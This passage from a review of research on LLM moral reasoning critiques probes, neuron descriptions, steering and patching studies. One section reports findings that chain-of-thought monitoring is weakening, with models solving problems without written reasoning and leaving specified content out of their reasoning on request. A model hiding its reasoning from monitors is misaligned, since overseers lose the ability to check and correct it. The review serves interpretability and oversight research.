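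Some of the recorded changes of framework come from the scoring itself, because the dominant framework usually leads by a small margin. Its median score was 35 points out of 100, and it received more than half the points in only 8 per cent of steps. In one GPT-5 trace that counts as deontological throughout, deontology and utilitarianism had equal scores in three of the four steps. In another, a change of framework was recorded because utilitarianism scored 34 points and two other frameworks scored 33 each. When Huang and colleagues repeated the scoring with a slightly different list of frameworks, the dominant framework changed in three of the twelve combinations of model and step, though the third step remained consequentialist in every model.

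Three human annotators checked samples of the scorer's work. Their divisions of the 100 points had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scorer's, where 1 means identical proportions. When points are spread fairly evenly, this measure can be high even if the scorer misses the dominant framework. A scorer that always gave each framework 20 points would reach 0.89 against a division of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5, without identifying any framework as dominant. The check therefore gives little assurance about the changes of dominant framework, on which the main results depend.

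Human annotators considered the changes of framework logically justified in 94 per cent of 90 judgments, but the scorer's average for justified transitions, which Huang and colleagues call "faithfulness", was only about 0.19 out of 1. Even that average is inflated, because traces without any change automatically received 1. Traces that did change framework averaged between 0.01 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues cite the low scores as a sign that most changes lack explicit justification, but the human judgments suggest otherwise.

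The annotators also rated consistent and changeable traces as equally coherent, at about 81 out of 100. They may not have noticed the changes, or the rating may have been too crude to register them, since 35 of the 90 ratings were exactly 80.

### Activations behind the written steps

Huang and colleagues also looked for the frameworks inside Llama and Qwen. They trained probes to predict the scorer's division of points from the activations at the end of each written step. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For Llama, the best probe had an error of 0.123, compared with 0.199 for an even split. Predicting a typical split without using the activations gave an error of 0.159, which is about half of the probe's improvement over the even split. For Qwen, the errors were 0.137 for the best probe, 0.189 for an even split and 0.165 for a typical split.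 A probe trained on one model and applied to the other did worse than the typical split.

The activations carry some information about which framework a particular step uses. But the probes used activations from after the model had written the step, so they may have detected its wording rather than whatever led the model to write it. Predicting the framework from activations recorded before the step began would be more informative.

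Huang and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between consistent and changeable traces and added it to the models' activations as they wrote. With steering, the accuracy advantage of consistent traces grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, while an advantage of 1.3 points disappeared in Llama. The steered models ran in a compressed form and the unsteered ones did not, so compression could account for some of the difference. Huang and colleagues also estimated that steering could reduce changes of framework by 6.7 per cent in Llama and 8.9 per cent in Qwen, but they did this by altering stored activations and applying a probe to them, without generating any text. Neither experiment shows that steering changes the reasons a model gives.

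### Whether the stated reason moved the verdict

Even a perfect extraction would give only the structure of the text. A model might write that the swimmer's life matters more even though it would have chosen whichever option came first in the question. Researchers usually call the fidelity of written reasoning its faithfulness, and they test it by changing the reasoning or the question.

One kind of test removes or replaces a model's reasoning. *MOREBENCH* collected expert-written arguments for both options in 30 moral cases. It recorded each model's choice after the model's own reasoning, after an expert's argument for the same choice and after an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The paper concluded that the models' reasoning was "moderately faithful", since its content could materially affect the final choice.

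This shows that a model can respond to reasons placed in its reasoning. The reasons it writes for itself may not affect its verdict in the same way, because it may have reached the verdict before writing them. The opposite result would also be ambiguous. If a model still chose to rescue the swimmer after someone deleted the sentence about drowning, it might have drawn that fact from the question again.

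*Think Before You Lie* (2026) examines the effect of reasoning as a whole, and concludes that it leads models towards honesty in dilemmas where honesty has a downside. The experiments measured whether a model recommended deception, not whether it would itself deceive. Like the effect of order in the trolley problems, this result is evidence that reasoning affects the answer, but it does not show which consideration was responsible.

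A second kind of test adds a cue to the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses cues that would suit this test. A model rewrites a personal dilemma, keeping the events the same, so that the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong or says that all their friends agree with them. Suppose that adding the friends' support changed the verdict in 20 of 100 dilemmas, and the reasoning mentioned the friends in only 5 of those 20. The stated reasons would then omit an influence on the verdict in up to 15 cases.

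A model's stated reasons can still be true when they leave out a cue that influenced it. The friends' support might lead a model to take the narrator's excuse more seriously, and the excuse might then decide the verdict, just as the model wrote. The written reasoning would be incomplete, and anyone who relied on it would be surprised by how the model judged the same events without the friends.

In the six dilemmas of *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, nearly all models broke the rule in cases about a trolley, stolen food or a promise, and nearly all followed it in a case about a doctor, whatever stage of moral development their reasoning displayed. The stated reasons could still be faithful, because the facts of a case should affect the verdict, and the same style of reasoning can support breaking one rule and keeping another. Detecting an unfaithful reason requires looking at the particular facts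 a model cites.

Experimenters can test those facts with the behavioural methods used on other agents. If a model writes that it waits because someone is on the bridge, an experimenter can remove that person from the scene and see whether the model still waits. The written reasoning supplies a candidate reason that the experimenter might have overlooked, and the model's choices provide evidence for or against it.

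### Reasoning that models do not write down

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to treat what they write as a record of how they reached an answer. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from several organisations, described written reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to oversee models, and warned that it might be fragile. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning revealed far more about its conduct than looking at its actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning revealed more. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance by reporting that models then had little ability to shape their reasoning on request.

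By the end of the year, the outlook for monitoring written reasoning was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how training affects models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their reasoning contains. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes in network design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expect the reasoning of more capable models to become harder to monitor. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence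 that better text prediction is associated with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was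 hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and made the reasoning of other models more relevant to their final answers. But reasoning that fully predicts a model's choice may still give no moral reason for it, as when a model writes "I will wait" and then waits.

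The mathematical results do not directly measure moral reasoning, but most of the dilemmas in these studies require much less working than a competition problem. A model needs only two facts and one priority to decide the bridge dilemma, and it could easily take them into account before writing anything. Its written reasons might still be accurate, but the verdict would not depend on them. Written reasoning is more likely to matter in long cases, where a model has to keep track of so many people, promises and risks that it cannot reach an answer without writing down some of its working.

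## Looking for moral concepts in a network's activity

If a language model decides the bridge dilemma before it writes anything, its activations must contain the facts that determine its decision. Researchers can record these activations and search them for moral concepts. Some train a probe to detect a concept they chose in advance, while others list the most active units and read a description of each. Neither method changes the network, so both can show only what information it contains.

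### Information that a network has but does not use

Suppose the robot that always stops at one particular square has a network that receives everyone's position as input. A probe could then easily tell from the first layer whether someone is in the water. Yet erasing this information from the activations would not change where the robot stops, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. A probe can also fail even though the network represents the information, if it does so in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

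The most common probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and report the concept if the total is high enough. A layer of a language model can have several thousand activations, so the probe has several thousand weights to adjust and may succeed by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task as a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe to predict them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If the probes get 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, selectivity is only 5 points, and the first probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

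*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the concept. This goes too far, as an invented example shows. A researcher trains a probe for harm on 200 sentences, half of which describe harm. The word "kill" occurs in 95 of the 100 harmful sentences and 5 of the harmless ones. The table compares a probe that detects only this word with an equally accurate one that detects harm itself.

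| Test | Probe for "kill" | Probe for harm |
|---|---|---|
| sentences like those in training | 95% | 95% |
| random labels | 50% | 50% |
| pairs in which both sentences contain "kill" | 50% | 95% |

Both probes have a selectivity of 45 points. The control task shows that neither is merely memorising, but not whether they detect harm or just a word that usually goes with it. To find out, the researcher needs a baseline that uses only the text, such as a program that counts words, and test sentences whose answers can't be guessed from individual words.

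Control tasks can also make a good probe look bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that was 74 per cent accurate on random labels for words, although other tests had suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. If the activations preserve which word the network received, a probe can learn the random label for each word.

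Probes trained to detect harm often detect its usual wording instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the same collections, but simple programs that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95 per cent. The researchers then had a language model make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63 and 92 per cent of these as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes classified more than 80 per cent correctly, which shows that they had relied heavily on the phrasing.

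Despite these results, activations may still contain more than wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He measured how often a probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one, which guessing would do at a rate of 0.5. The probes beat a text-only program by 0.15 to 0.20. On prompts from other collections, their advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A probe for danger on the bridge would have the same weakness if every drowning scene in its training data mentioned splashing.

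### Fifty-four moral prompts

A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, instead began with whatever was active. They gave the language model in the title 54 moral prompts and used the interpretability platform Transluce to list its active neurons, each with a written description. Neurons here are units in the middle of each layer. The prompts came in four groups:

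- 17 dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself
- 6 role-playing scenarios, in one of which a doctor must decide whether to authorise a human sacrifice
- 15 trolley cases with different ways of diverting the trolley
- 16 trolley cases with different people on the tracks.

Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four targets for an audit of this kind. Prevalence is the share of active neurons that relate to ethics. Ranking is how high these neurons appear in a list sorted by activation. Behaviour is what the model recommends, and causal contribution is how much the ethics-related neurons influence that recommendation. The study measured the first three.

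The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm", "fair" or "safety", except for 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in an unrelated sense. The analysis covered between 21,000 and 50,000 neurons for a typical prompt, and about 5 per cent of them were ethics-related in every group. But the researchers had no prompts on ordinary subjects for comparison. A request for a bread recipe might produce the same percentage, in which case the figure would not be evidence of how the model handles moral questions.

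The ranking differed more between groups. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron had a median position of 3 in both trolley groups and 9 in the other two. In the trolley cases, about two of the ten highest-ranked neurons were ethics-related, four times the overall share. But this result depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethics-related, the median positions in the trolley groups went from 3 to 6 and 7, and the share among the top ten was about twice the overall share.

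Chance may also have affected the rankings, since the analysis used only one response to each prompt. Two of the prompts happened to differ only in spacing. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was fourth for one and second for the other, and only six of their top ten neurons were the same.

A high rank is also hard to interpret. Transluce divides each neuron's activation by an extreme value for that neuron, so a high rank means that the activation is unusually strong for that neuron, which might still have little effect on the output. The scores also cover both the prompt and the model's response. A neuron for ethical dilemmas could therefore rank high because the model was writing the words "ethical dilemma", much as the probes of Huang and colleagues may have detected the wording of a step the model had already written.

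Dasdan and colleagues suggest that ethics-related neurons appear near the top when a prompt involves concrete harm to identifiable people, whether or not it uses moral language. A request to rank five moral foundations, such as care and fairness, was full of moral language, but its first ethics-related neuron was in position 78. Some prompts don't fit this pattern. A question about the role of the United States in the world had an ethics-related neuron in second place, while the first one for a scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child was in position 37.

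Many of the other high-ranked neurons matched the setting of the prompt. For example, when the trolley case involved overriding software, a neuron described as "Override" ranked near the top. The researchers propose that a prompt's vocabulary selects a frame, such as railways or medicine, and that the model works out its answer within that frame. They acknowledge the simpler explanation that neurons associated with particular words are active when those words occur.

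Of the 31 trolley cases, the model recommended intervening in 19, gave no definite recommendation in 11, and recommended against intervening in one, where five wealthy people were on one track and a homeless person on the other. These responses came from different runs than the neuron data, so nobody can check which neurons were active when the model gave a particular response.

### Why a small share need not mean a small role

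Dasdan and colleagues argue that the 5 per cent does not show that ethics plays a minor part in the model's answers, because knowledge of medicine, law or numbers can be part of a competent moral judgment. In the bridge dilemma, detecting that someone is drowning might depend on a neuron described as "rivers and swimming". Their rule would not count that neuron, one of 40,000, as ethics-related, even though the whole decision could depend on it.

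A large share would not prove a large role either. Thousands of ethics-related neurons could be active because the model was about to discuss ethics, while something else determined its verdict. Only the fourth target, causal contribution, addresses this. Measuring it requires changing the activations, as Yu and co-authors did in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A small network trained on the Moral Machine

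The difference between containing information and using it is easier to study in a network that only makes choices. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained such a network on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The network has 104,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 8 billion in the Llama model. Its input is the number of each of 23 types of character, such as doctors, criminals and cats, in each of two groups. It predicted people's choices with 77 per cent accuracy in scenarios that were not in its training data. The paper does not report how accurate a simple rule such as "spare the larger group" would be, so it is unclear how much the network learned beyond counting.

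The network has two layers, numbered 0 and 1. The table shows what the researchers looked for and where they found it.

| Target | Technique | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| influence of each type of character | comparing choices with and without it in 20,000 artificial scenarios | largest for pregnant women (+0.12) and criminals (−0.10) |
| bias against criminals | correlating attention with choices | mainly layer 0 |
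| bias in favour of humans over animals | correlating attention with choices | mainly layer 1 |
| overall score of each group | circuit probing | 45 of 256 neurons in layer 1 |

The first technique examines only the network's inputs and outputs. After adjusting for group size, a pregnant woman's presence raised the probability of sparing her group by an average of 0.12, while an old woman's lowered it by 0.06 and a homeless person's by 0.04. One could estimate similar weights from any agent's choices. Few moral theories would count all of these weights as reasons, even if they describe the network accurately.

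The evidence for the two biases comes from the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of its input. Goel and colleagues gave a component of the network a high importance score if its attention varied a lot and the variation correlated with biased choices. They suggest that the network identifies criminals early, from a single item of input, and compares humans with animals later, when it can combine several items. This is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, and attention could vary with a choice without causing it.

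The researchers also used circuit probing. They first derived a weight for each type of character from the network's choices and added up the weights on each side. They then searched for a small set of neurons from which they could tell which side had the higher total, and found 45 that identified it with about 95 per cent accuracy. But when they switched these neurons off, the network's choices still agreed with the totals 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent before. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the neurons they found did contribute something.

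Other parts of the network may carry the same information and make up for the loss of the 45 neurons, or these neurons may hold little more than a copy of a result computed elsewhere. Anyone who had seen only the 95 per cent figure would probably have concluded that they made the decision.

A fourth technique estimates how much each input contributed to a single choice. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the "criminal" input had by far the highest relevance, at 0.27. But the inputs for male and female doctors each had 0.03, more than the 0.01 for men, although the scenario included no doctors. The absence of doctors might have affected the choice, or the method might produce small values that mean nothing. It is hard to say which without a baseline.

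### How far to trust a neuron's description

A list of active neurons is useful only if the neurons' descriptions are accurate. To describe a neuron, Transluce collects the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model proposes several descriptions. A second model then predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and the platform keeps the description that gives the best predictions. Dasdan and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions were accurate for their own prompts.

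For years, many researchers doubted that they could usefully describe single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break activations into a larger number of simpler features.

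Several studies in 2026 supported a return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that an explanation built from neurons needs no more units than one built from autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

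In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the network's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in the same Llama model that Dasdan and colleagues studied is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". Its automatic description, which is the same kind as those in the moral study, does not mention John.

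A description of what activates a neuron can therefore leave out what the neuron does. A neuron that is active in passages about ethical dilemmas might help the model choose an option, or it might only make the word "however" more likely. In both cases, it would get the same description and count the same way toward ethics-related activity.

Newer descriptions are better. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in another model and write descriptions from the results. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test for a moral concept. Random text seldom mentions a drowning person, so the description "water" would do almost as well as "someone in danger". In a harder test, the researchers switched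 a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide evidence closer to the moral case. They chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally did better than a keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than particular words.

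Even if each neuron is easy to describe, there may be too many to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to predict text almost as well as the unaltered model. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

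### From active concepts to an order of reasons

A complete and accurate list of a network's active concepts would still not show which reason defeats which. For example, two simple robots might each have one neuron for a drowning person, with activation D, and one for a person on the bridge, with activation B. The first robot attempts the rescue if 3D − 2B is above zero, and the second if 2D − 3B is above zero. In the bridge dilemma, D and B are both 1 in both robots, so their lists of active concepts are identical. But the first robot's total is 1, so it attempts the rescue, while the second's is −1, so it waits.

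The difference lies in the weights that connect the neurons to the choice, and no probe for either fact would reveal it. Ranking the neurons by activation would not reveal it either. If B rose to 1.4 in the first robot, the person on the bridge would rank first, but the total would be 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and the robot would still attempt the rescue. Researchers could train a probe to predict the choice itself, but it would show only which option the robot chose.

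To recover the priority, a researcher has to trace the connections between neurons. The method of Arora and colleagues does this for language models by estimating how neurons affect one another and the output, which yields a circuit instead of a list. For the first robot, a circuit would show the drowning person counting 3 for the rescue and the person on the bridge counting 2 against. This is closer to a reason graph, but it covers only one scene, and a priority has to hold across many. The circuit could also distinguish two cases that the choice alone cannot. If the person on the bridge still counts against the rescue, the drowning person's need outweighs that reason. If the neuron for the bridge is active but no longer affects the choice, the emergency may have silenced the reason altogether.

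## Changing a network's activity to test whether a reason is used

Researchers test whether a network uses a fact it contains by changing some of its activity during a run and seeing whether the output changes. They can remove activity (ablation), replace it with activity from another run (patching) or add a chosen direction to it (steering).

### Ablation, patching and steering

The robot described earlier attempts a rescue whenever 3D − 2B is above zero, where D and B are the activities of its neurons for a drowning person and a person on the bridge. In the dilemma, the total is 1. If a researcher ablates the drowning neuron by setting D to 0, the total falls to −2 and the robot waits, so the neuron is necessary for the rescue in this scene. Ablating the bridge neuron instead raises the total to 3, and the robot still attempts the rescue. As in the example of the cake, recording only the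 choice misses reasons that were outweighed, so researchers should also measure how much the total changes.

Ablation can also miss a fact that the network stores twice. If the robot had a second drowning neuron with the same weight, the total in the dilemma would be 4. Ablating either neuron would leave a total of 1 and the robot would still attempt the rescue, so neither neuron would be necessary even though the decision depends on the fact. Ablation can also overstate a neuron's importance. If a neuron's activation is normally never zero, setting it to zero can disrupt much more than the one fact. Many researchers use the neuron's average activation instead to reduce this risk.

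In patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose there is only a person on the bridge, so the total is −2 and the robot waits. Copying D = 1 from a run in which someone was drowning raises the total to 1, and the robot attempts a rescue. The copied activation is enough to change the decision, given everything else in this scene. Since it comes from a real run, it is also an activation the network produces by itself.

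Steering, by contrast, can change a decision through a neuron that could never change it in normal use. Suppose the robot has a third neuron, for the colour of its parcel, with a weight of 0.5 and an activation that never exceeds 1. With only a person on the bridge, this neuron can raise the total to −1.5 at most, so the robot waits. If a researcher adds 5 to the neuron's activation, the total becomes 0.5 and the robot sets off on a rescue. Steering experiments therefore need controls, such as steering in random directions by the same amount and checking outputs that ought to stay the same.

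### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. They looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

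They collected more than 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation and a similar number in which someone breaks a mere social convention. In one of the care scenes, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote most of the scenes and human experts reviewed them. The researchers then recorded each model's activations at the end of every scene and calculated, for each layer,

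direction for care = average over care scenes − average over convention scenes.

They scaled each direction to length 1. The convention scenes are a sensible comparison because they have the same form and a similar length, and there was no shared difference in emotional tone that could explain all five directions.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. One measure was the chance that a post about a foundation scores higher along that foundation's direction than a non-moral comparison post. A useless direction would give 0.5. In the base models, the median ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These separations are weak, especially as the researchers used the best layer for each foundation, though Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". The results do support the more modest conclusion that models learn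 some of this structure from predicting text, before anyone trains them to give good answers.

The loyalty and authority foundations also lay close together in all 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. A researcher who adds the loyalty direction may therefore be adding much of the authority direction too.

For four of the models, the researchers used existing sparse autoencoders to break the directions into simpler features. In every fourth layer, they selected the ten features closest to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described these features from the passages that activated them most, and human reviewers checked the descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Less convincingly, one feature assigned to authority responded to mentions of assistants, as in "assistant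 professor", and one assigned to fairness responded to the quality of scientific studies. No feature had a confident description involving loyalty.

### How much steering changed

Yu and colleagues then added or subtracted each direction at one layer, using up to 20 per cent of the typical size of that layer's activations. The model rated statements from a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated its average rating from the probabilities it gave to the five answers. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost in a straight line as they added more of the direction.

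The size of the effect varied widely. The overall slope was 1.42 for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.41 for its base version. At the strongest setting, these slopes amount to changes of about 0.28 and 0.08 points on the five-point scale. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding changes were about 0.52 and 0.03 points. In the Qwen models, instruction training instead reduced the slopes to between a half and a quarter of their size in the base versions. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the ratings for care responded almost six times as strongly as those for authority.

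The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks, because almost any smooth response is close to a straight line if the changes are small enough. The researchers also searched all of a model's layers for the steepest rise that fitted a line well, and a random direction would probably raise the rating in at least one of them. They do not report steering along random directions, which would show how large a slope to expect by chance, or how steering one foundation affected ratings for the other four. The larger slopes are probably real effects of the directions, but it is hard to say how specific they are to one foundation.

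Steering with the ten sparse features together had a larger effect than steering with the foundation's own direction in 17 of 20 comparisons, but it could also do more damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 3.4 percentage points with the features and at most 0.6 with the direction. Across the 11 models that took the test while steered along a foundation's direction, the largest loss was 2.25 points. Doubling the steering strength increased the largest loss to 5.2 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's stable score means little, because the model scored 26 per cent even without steering, and guessing among four options would give 25.

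Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully measure side effects such as changes in bias, toxicity or refusals. Refusals matter because a model steered towards care might start to decline harmless requests. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) examined refusals for another method that uses moral directions, and reported fewer incorrect refusals and better resistance to attempts to obtain harmful answers.

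A further experiment tested whether the effects extend beyond one questionnaire. The researchers steered 14 models along the difference between care and authority, which should raise ratings of values such as benevolence and lower ratings of values such as conformity on a separate questionnaire. The ratings moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, but these cases overlap because two of the six values per model are composites that share questions with the others. Answers to a question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of the 14 models.

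Even a perfect result on questionnaires would not show which reasons take priority over others. Steering towards care might make a model rate compassion more highly without changing its choice in the bridge dilemma, because both the swimmer and the person on the bridge need care. To connect these directions to a reason theory, researchers would have to steer models while they decide cases in which the foundations conflict.

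### A moral bias added in training

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) used patching to study the Knobe effect. This is people's tendency to call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones, even when the person who caused them was equally indifferent to both. In one of the 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The size of the Knobe effect is the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

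The effect was small in base models and much larger after fine-tuning, further training that teaches them to give answers people prefer. Among 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios, the effect was 3.15. The researchers then ran both versions of a model on the same scenario and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the base model. The last column gives the smallest effect that remained after patching any one layer this way.

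| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

Raimondi and colleagues' design cannot quite show their conclusion that the bias is localised in a few middle to late layers. A layer's activations carry everything that the earlier layers pass on, so replacing them removes the effect of all the fine-tuned layers up to that point. The patched model is in effect the base model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model after it. Its low scores show that the later fine-tuned layers do not produce the bias by themselves, but the changes responsible could still be spread over all the earlier layers.

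The paper reports the gap between the patched models' ratings for bad and good side effects, but not the ratings themselves. A patched model that gave every scenario the same rating would also have a gap of zero. This is a reasonable worry because the patched Llama and Mistral models have smaller gaps than their base versions, although choosing the best layer might also explain the difference.

The benchmark results suggest that patching also undid other effects of fine-tuning. Mistral's score fell from 0.559 to 0.461 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and rose from 0.534 to 0.593 on MMLU. Both scores moved most of the way back to those of the base model. The paper describes the method as surgical, but Mistral's average over four tests hardly changed partly because these two scores moved in opposite directions. Patching may still disrupt a model less than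 ablation does. Raimondi and colleagues cite work by Chandna and colleagues, who set activations to zero to find the sources of bias and made their models worse at other tasks.

### Instructions to be more moral

Steering may also explain how a plain instruction can improve a model's conduct. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, had six models complete sentences that began offensively and then revise their answers to be respectful and non-toxic. One revision lowered average toxicity by 0.13 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also revised descriptions of what someone does in an everyday situation. Before revision, a classifier estimated the probability that the action respected social norms at about 0.85 to 0.92. This rose to about 0.99 when the models were told to respect the norms and fell below 0.09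 when they were told to violate them.

The researchers measured how the activations changed between the first answer and the revision, and called the average change a prompt-induced shift. They compared this shift with a direction calculated from separate examples of toxic and non-toxic text. The two were more similar than chance would explain, since random directions had a similarity of about 0.001. An instruction to be more concise produced a weaker similarity than the moral instructions did. The result held when they took the direction from a different collection of texts.

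Lee and colleagues then added the shift to models that had received no instruction to revise. This reduced toxicity more than the instruction did in all six models, so the shift is sufficient to change behaviour. But the comparison favours the shift, because they report its strongest effect across many layers and strengths, while they tested only two fixed wordings of the instruction. They also used the random directions only to check similarity, and report no results from adding them to the models.

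Their conclusion that this kind of steering drives self-correction needs another test. They calculated the shift from the text of the revised answers, so it may partly reflect the nicer wording of that text, whatever caused the model to write it. To test whether the shift is necessary, researchers could give the model the instruction while removing the shift's direction from its activations. If the model still revised its answer just as well, the instruction must work at least partly in some other way.

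Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, explain self-correction differently. They attribute it to moral concepts that repeated instructions activate and that make the model less uncertain. Some of the same researchers had argued in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) that self-correction is superficial, partly because the instructions only slightly changed the activations. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. When B is 1, raising D from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the robot that compares 3D with 2B switch from waiting to rescuing.

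Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, paid more attention to specificity in a pilot study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They set a threshold by steering the model on neutral prompts, and counted a shift in its stance on a moral question as a success only if the shift exceeded that threshold in the expected direction. They also checked that gentle steering left the answers to neutral prompts unchanged. When they steered only the neurons whose activity differed most between contrasting prompts, adding the steering direction shifted the stance one way and subtracting it shifted the stance back. These controls make it less likely that the effect is a general disturbance, though steering can change how likely each answer to a neutral prompt is without changing the answer the model gives.

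### Testing a whole reason graph

A reason theory implies that a network has separate states for several facts and that these states combine according to a priority order. None of these experiments tests all of this. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed into a method for neural networks, can test the theory as a whole. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definitions. The researcher writes the theory as a small program with a node for each intermediate result, matches each node to some part of the network's activity, and then makes corresponding changes to the program and the network. If the theory describes how the network works, their outputs should agree.

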